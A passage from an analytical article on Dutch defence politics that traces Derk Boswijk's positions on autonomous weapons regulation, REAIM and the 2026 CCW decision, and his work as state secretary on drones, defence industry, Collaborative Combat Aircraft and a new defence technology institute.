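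The Spanish summit came close to the outcome Boswijk had warned about, since the United States, NATO's most powerful member, did not support the summit's text. But the Netherlands was not alone, because allies such as Germany, France, Canada and the United Kingdom did support it. The text also created no legal obligations, so it did not carry the military risk he associated with a treaty.

Apart from his remarks in October 2022, Boswijk said little about REAIM in parliament. On 4 December 2024 six members from other parties tabled a motion on it, which Boswijk did not sign. In *Motie van het lid Olger van Dijk c.s*, Olger van Dijk (not the SP member Van Dijk), Van der Wal and colleagues (2024) asked the government to keep a leading role in the international dialogue on military AI, to work towards international standards if possible, and to report back in 2025.

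In a letter of 15 December 2025, just before that deadline, the defence minister credited the Netherlands with putting responsible military AI on the international agenda, but added that conflicting geopolitical interests limit the prospects for common standards (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The civilian uses of AI and the speed of its development also make regulation harder.

The letter was on the agenda of a committee debate on 28 January 2026, less than four weeks before Boswijk became state secretary. Boswijk did not attend, and Van Lanschot spoke for the CDA. Van Lanschot encouraged the cabinet to keep leading the international discussion, but insisted on a "human in the loop" and said that AI must never fully replace human judgement, especially in matters of life and death. Taken literally, "human in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, whereas a Goalkeeper in automatic mode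 fires without that approval. Van Lanschot did not say whether he meant the phrase that strictly.

Ruben Brekelmans, then Minister of Defence, gave an answer similar to Boswijk's 2022 position. He wanted common rules so that states could hold one another to account, but not rules that would make the Netherlands fall behind its opponents. He also warned that a few progressive countries could easily write something that the states that matter would ignore. He was proud of a UN resolution on military AI that the Netherlands had submitted with South Korea and the General Assembly had adopted by a large majority. When Van Lanschot asked whether he wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI, he said it was too early to tell.

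### The UN decision of November 2026

The members of the CCW had their next chance to act at a review conference in Geneva. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the draft mandate that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer put forward on 23 October. The mandate provided for fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Seven countries from different regions had asked for a faster timetable, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

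*Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) gave the conference dates as 16 to 20 November, but governments did not reach a decision until 21 November. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that they had agreed to start developing international rules after thirteen years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

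The Netherlands is a party to the CCW and therefore took part in the consensus. A month before the decision, the Dutch cabinet's *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026) answered the defence committee's request to explain how the cabinet handled the risks of developing, buying and using unmanned systems.

For now, the decision avoids the conflict Boswijk foresaw in 2022, because the Netherlands is negotiating in the CCW alongside the United States and its other allies. That conflict would arise if most European allies wanted a binding protocol and the United States refused to join. Boswijk has made no known public comment on the decision.

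## Drones, defence industry and AI in parliament and in government

In 2021 Boswijk argued that Western countries need their own arms industry if they want to set ethical limits on weapons. After 2022 he turned from the rules for autonomous weapons to the industry that would make them, and his motions dealt with money, factories and procurement. Since February 2026 he has been responsible for buying military equipment, and members of parliament have pressed him harder on dependence on the United States than on autonomous weapons.

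### Motions on the defence industry

Boswijk worked on the subject with Gijs Tuinman of the farmers' party BBB, who later preceded him as state secretary. They wrote a policy paper, and the Ministerie van Defensie, the defence ministry, referred to the cabinet's response in a 2024 letter on the defence industry. They also tabled a motion asking the government to look into exceptions for military projects that consist largely of developing a new concept, or into interpreting existing exceptions more broadly. The motion was probably about procurement rules, since a ministry cannot easily put a product out to tender before knowing what it will look like. The ministry treated the motion as settled in an internal memo in 2024.

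Boswijk also wanted defence spending to be predictable. In the budget debate of 3 December 2024, he pressed a member of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA on this (Tweede Kamer, 2024). He argued that long-term investments are vulnerable because the make-up of the Kamer can change completely in ten years, and gave his own party's fortunes as an example. Parliament had put climate targets into law for the same reason. A week later he was due to defend a bill to do the same for defence spending. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and obliges the government to spend at least 2% of GDP on defence.

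On 19 June 2025 he tabled two motions in a short plenary debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Defensie-industrie*. Motion no. 135, co-signed by three other members, asked the cabinet to set out what it would take to establish a munitions factory in the Netherlands. The plans had to cover high-value munitions, munitions for drones, the reuse of old munitions and the supply of scarce raw materials. Tuinman, by then state secretary, left the judgement to the Kamer. He particularly liked the idea of reusing old munitions, a field in which he said the Netherlands was far advanced.

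Boswijk alone submitted motion no. 136, which concerned a report by IDEA, a group of military reservists who had examined why the Dutch arms industry could not expand faster. They had identified eight bottlenecks, six of which lay with the government. Companies lacked money to start production before they were paid, their suppliers had trouble financing their share of the work, and the government did not commit for long enough. Boswijk asked the government to carry out all of IDEA's recommendations and report on progress every year. Ruben Brekelmans, the defence minister, left the decision on this motion to the Kamer as well, and said he would like to include the progress in a report he already sent each year.

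In *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA)*, Boswijk (2025) reminded the ministers on 10 November that the Kamer had adopted no. 136 and asked what they had done so far. An internal memo that the Ministerie van Defensie wrote in late 2025 lists munitions production in the Netherlands and a partnership with the manufacturer VDL among the subjects of a progress letter to parliament. On 3 June 2026 Jagtenberg, a member for D66, asked Boswijk, who was by then state secretary, how far the government had got with the IDEA motion he had written.

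Neither of Boswijk's June 2025 motions mentions AI or human control. The closest topic they cover is munitions for drones. This is consistent with his 2021 argument, but a defence industry gives a government influence over how weapons develop only if the government attaches conditions to its orders, and Boswijk did not ask for any in these motions.

### The first months in government

The Kamer debated the defence budget on 4 and 5 March 2026, less than two weeks after Boswijk took office. Peter de Groot of the VVD asked how the Netherlands could compete with China and the United States in AI without "suffocating" itself in stricter ethical rules than theirs. Boswijk had expressed a similar worry in 2022, that Western countries would restrain themselves while others did not.

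Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk (2026) gave the cabinet's written answer in *Antwoorden op vragen gesteld tijdens begrotingsbehandeling Defensie 2026*. They agreed that a lead in AI was essential to military effectiveness and wanted to achieve the necessary scale through NATO and the EU, but they did not accept that ethics slows innovation. They wrote that the ministry builds ethical and legal requirements into a system from the start of design, which prevents delays later and ensures that new applications comply with the law as soon as they are ready. A new compliance office was to help projects through the process quickly.

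This answer is reasonable where a rule affects how engineers build a system. Designing in a way for an operator to call off an attack is cheaper than adding one later. The answer does not help where a rule excludes a capability altogether, as the Dutch position on fully autonomous weapons does. De Groot's question also applied to that case, and the ministers' answer did not mention human control.

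On 24 April the two ministers sent parliament their plans for the cabinet's term. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk (2026), in *Beleidsbrief ministerie van Defensie*, announced that the defence budget would grow to 2.8% of GDP during that term, on the way to the 3.5% NATO members had agreed to reach by 2035. They wanted to combine large numbers of replaceable systems with advanced ones, and to use uncrewed systems where possible because these would reduce the risk to soldiers, act faster and keep operations going for longer. At least half of all equipment should come from the Netherlands and the rest of Europe, and the ministry should buy at least 40% jointly with other countries.

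The letter lists AI, drones and data among the technologies that increasingly determine who wins a war. Its passages on innovation and digital transformation are about speed, secure communications and making better decisions than the opponent. They do not cover how much control people should keep over weapons.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The United States is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters and carry out tasks for them. Boswijk inherited the Dutch decision to join the programme from Tuinman, who had explained it to parliament on 19 December 2025. Boswijk answered further written questions on 7 April 2026. The Netherlands takes part in research and has not committed to buying any aircraft.

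Members objected in a committee debate on equipment on 3 June. According to the Tweede Kamer's provisional transcript, Jagtenberg, an aerospace engineer, wanted to stay in the American programme because the armed forces had to learn how such aircraft work, but she also wanted the Netherlands to develop its own uncrewed fighter at the same time. Laurens Dassen of the pan-European party Volt was more critical. He noted that no other European country had joined, and he feared that, as with the F-35, the armed forces would become less and less likely to give up the system once they had learned to work with it.

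The committee ran out of time and continued on 10 June, when Boswijk gave the cabinet's reply. According to the Tweede Kamer's corrected report, he said the Netherlands was helping to develop uncrewed combat aircraft "with a high degree of autonomy" to learn from them. The research organisations TNO and NLR were taking part, which gave the Netherlands access to test and simulation data. Australia had also joined. He did not say how much participation cost.

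Boswijk considered a purely Dutch aircraft unrealistic. He said that if he asked every branch of the armed forces what it needed, the requests would total 80 billion euros, and 19 billion was available. A European aircraft had also become less likely, because a Franco-German project for a new fighter had collapsed a few days earlier. Jagtenberg concluded that the Netherlands would be stuck with the Americans unless it started something itself. She added that it might not need aircraft as large as those the United States was building, and that Dutch companies could make something cheaper. Boswijk promised to look again at what the Netherlands could contribute to a European system, and to discuss it in Germany and France in the following days.

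Dassen and Van Baarle, of the party DENK, had asked whether taking part would lead to a purchase. Boswijk replied that it created no obligation and involved no lock-in. That settles the legal question, but Dassen was concerned about habit, since a country can become dependent on a system without having promised to buy it. Boswijk largely conceded this, saying that the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy was on his mind too. He called his approach a two-track policy. Dassen objected that there was only one track as long as no European project existed, and Boswijk acknowledged that the European track had just fallen away.

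Only one part of his answer touched on limits to the use of AI. Dassen had asked whether the programme would increase Dutch dependence on Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Boswijk said the Netherlands would use and exchange data on its own terms and apply its own standards. He referred to an agreement on the responsible use of AI. He had forgotten its abbreviation but thought Brekelmans had initiated it. He probably meant REAIM, although its first summit took place before Brekelmans became minister. If so, the standards he relied on are not legally binding.

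Neither Boswijk nor any member mentioned human control over the aircraft on 10 June. Under the Dutch test, whether a high degree of autonomy is acceptable depends on what it covers. An aircraft that keeps formation and avoids missiles by itself, but attacks only when a pilot approves the target, would be a partially autonomous weapon. An aircraft that could search an area and choose targets without anyone being able to predict or limit the result would be a fully autonomous one. Dutch policy permits the research in either case. The distinction would matter once the Netherlands considered buying the aircraft. If Dassen is right, refusing to buy it would be harder by then.

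Parliament may also find it difficult to discuss such details in public. Boswijk said he understood the problem, because as a member of parliament he had found confidential briefings "super irritating" and could do little with what he learned. Kati Piri of GroenLinks-PvdA, which had become PRO by the second debate, then complained that the ministry's list of confidential subjects covered everything, since it included details of equipment, weapon systems and innovation. Boswijk replied only that he looked forward to discussing it.

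### Lessons from Ukraine

In 2022 Boswijk told the Kamer that the country with the best technology often won wars. But on 10 June 2026 he cited a recent book, *War and Power*, for the lesson that the country that adapts fastest wins, rather than the one with the best equipment. The innovation he wanted was therefore less a new type of drone than a new way of working, in which the armed forces, companies and research institutes cooperate closely and soldiers quickly learn to use the results. He mentioned an exercise then under way in the Netherlands and Germany, in which 7,000 soldiers were practising with drones and jammers.

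Boswijk did not expect drones to dominate for good. He had seen an interview with a Ukrainian soldier about front lines where drones make a 30-kilometre strip impassable and cause 90% of the casualties. The soldier warned against treating this as the new normal, because someone will invent a way to bring the drones down. Boswijk agreed and pointed out that Ukraine still needed artillery and Patriot missiles. Jagtenberg said the Ukrainians had turned to drones because they were short of artillery, and concluded that the Netherlands should ask what effect it wants to achieve before deciding which existing system to replace.

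Boswijk's reasoning also affected his defence purchases. When the United States offered the Netherlands a place near the front of the queue for another Patriot system, he thought the country could not risk refusing and waiting for a European alternative. The ministry had spent about 6.5 billion euros with American suppliers over five years and had since reported another 730 million.

Boswijk defended buying some equipment from Israel, such as systems that protect vehicles and helicopters, because no other supplier could provide the same protection. Piri objected that the Israeli contracts covered more than armoured vehicles, and asked whether Israel had really been the only option. Boswijk answered that there was no alternative to some of the other systems either. He denied that he was choosing security over morality, arguing that the safety of Dutch soldiers was also an ethical matter and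 weighed more heavily for a Dutch government. He had also cited soldiers' safety when defending autonomous weapons in 2022.

### A Dutch version of DARPA

The coalition agreement promised a Dutch organisation modelled on DARPA, the American agency that funds high-risk military research. Its working title was the Defence Innovation and Scaling Authority, or DIOA. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), sent on 2 June, tasked it with securing a technological lead by developing new technologies and scaling them up. It would also help pay for research with universities and institutes. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was setting up a separate agency, NADI, for disruptive innovation in general.

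Piri had questioned the plan during the budget debate. The Tweede Kamer's record for 4 March, *Begrotingen Defensie en Defensiematerieelbegrotingsfonds 2026*, shows that she thought a DARPA made sense for Europe but doubted that the Netherlands was large enough, and that she asked where the money would come from. The internal memo *Stand van zaken Defensie Innovatie Opschaling Autoriteit* (2026) shows that the ministry was still working on the funding three months later. In the June debate, Maes van Lanschot of the CDA assumed that DIOA would receive 10% of the equipment budget.

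When Van Lanschot asked how he would divide the money, Boswijk described two tracks but gave no figures. Part would go to inventions that might produce something comparable to GPS or the internet in ten or fifteen years. The rest would go to products that already worked but that nobody had yet produced in quantity. He thought the Netherlands fell short on the second track. On one of his first visits as a member of parliament, he had seen a Dutch uncrewed system that was now driving around Ukraine in large numbers. In his view, the Netherlands should have scaled it up and exported it long ago. He wanted the ministry to become the first customer for products that its units had tested successfully, and then to persuade allies to buy them.

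IDEA had described this same problem, and DIOA can be seen as Boswijk's attempt to solve it from within government. He accepted that some projects would fail, and told Van Lanschot that politicians had to take responsibility for those risks instead of blaming lawyers for pointing them out. He told Dassen that the most foolish thing DIOA could do was to throw itself into AI and imagine it was alone, when some 27 other European countries were probably doing the same. He proposed exchanging staff with Germany so that the two countries would not duplicate each other's work.

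On 5 November 2026 Boswijk launched the National Institute for Defence Technology (NIDT) at a barracks in Stroe. It seems to be DIOA under the better name he had promised. It will receive 350 million euros a year from 2028, according to NPO Radio 1's *Derk Boswijk (Defensie) over belang nieuw instituut*. That is probably much less than a tenth of the equipment budget, so either the cabinet has lowered its ambition or it counts other spending towards that tenth.

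The institute's first assignment is to protect the North Sea against the threat from Russia, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nieuw Defensie-instituut moet innovatie radicaal versnellen* (2026). Yeşilgöz had already announced related purchases on 5 March, including sensors, satellites and four lightly crewed ships to investigate suspicious activity at sea, according to the Tweede Kamer's record, *Begrotingen Defensie en Defensiematerieelbegrotingsfonds 2026* (2026).

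### The white paper and drone software

Yeşilgöz and Boswijk presented the 2026 defence white paper, the Defensienota, on 29 June. It makes drones and other uncrewed systems the standard in the armed forces, according to Nieuws.nl's *Onbemande systemen worden de norm bij de Nederlandse krijgsmacht* (2026). Within five years they should account for more than half of all operational effects, as Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal* reported. The plan closely links this change to the digitalisation of the armed forces, according to NL Times' *Dutch military to expand drone warfare across all forces* (2026). Earlier that month, Boswijk had told the committee that the mix of crewed and uncrewed systems might include tanks with uncrewed vehicles around them and frigates working with uncrewed boats.

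Monterie (2026), in *Nederlandse drone-industrie krijgt forse impuls*, reported in June that the Ministerie van Defensie would buy drones worth 250 million euros from Dutch companies for Ukraine, using half of a new aid package. The ministry had also started two competitions, of 15 and 30 million euros, in which companies develop solutions with the armed forces. The winners could gain a long-term relationship with the ministry, the kind of commitment IDEA had found lacking.

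In July the ministry agreed to invest more than 30 million euros in Intelic over three years. The company makes software that controls uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles from different manufacturers (Nieuws.nl, *Defensie investeert miljoenen in dronesoftware Intelic*, 2026). The agreement gives the state an option on a golden share, which typically carries a veto over major decisions such as a sale to a foreign buyer. Bolhuis, a member of parliament, asked which formal criteria had led to that decision and how it related to the rules on public spending. Boswijk replied on 27 August in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Bolhuis* (2026).

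A golden share could keep the software in trusted hands, but it would not determine how much the software may decide. That question becomes more important as the number of uncrewed systems grows. An uncrewed system need not be autonomous, since a soldier can steer a single drone by remote control. But if uncrewed systems are to produce more than half of the armed forces' effects, one person will probably have to supervise many of them at once while software does more of the work. Whether that person still has meaningful human control would depend on how many systems they supervise, how much time they have and what the software shows them.

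That summer, in NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris Boswijk ziet Oekraïne innoveren en roept oppositie op*, Boswijk also called for a political discussion of how far the Netherlands may go on the offensive in its hybrid conflict with Russia, fought with means such as cyberattacks and sabotage. On 24 September, the defence committee itself raised safety and legal responsibility in the request that led to the Dutch cabinet's October letter on uncrewed systems.
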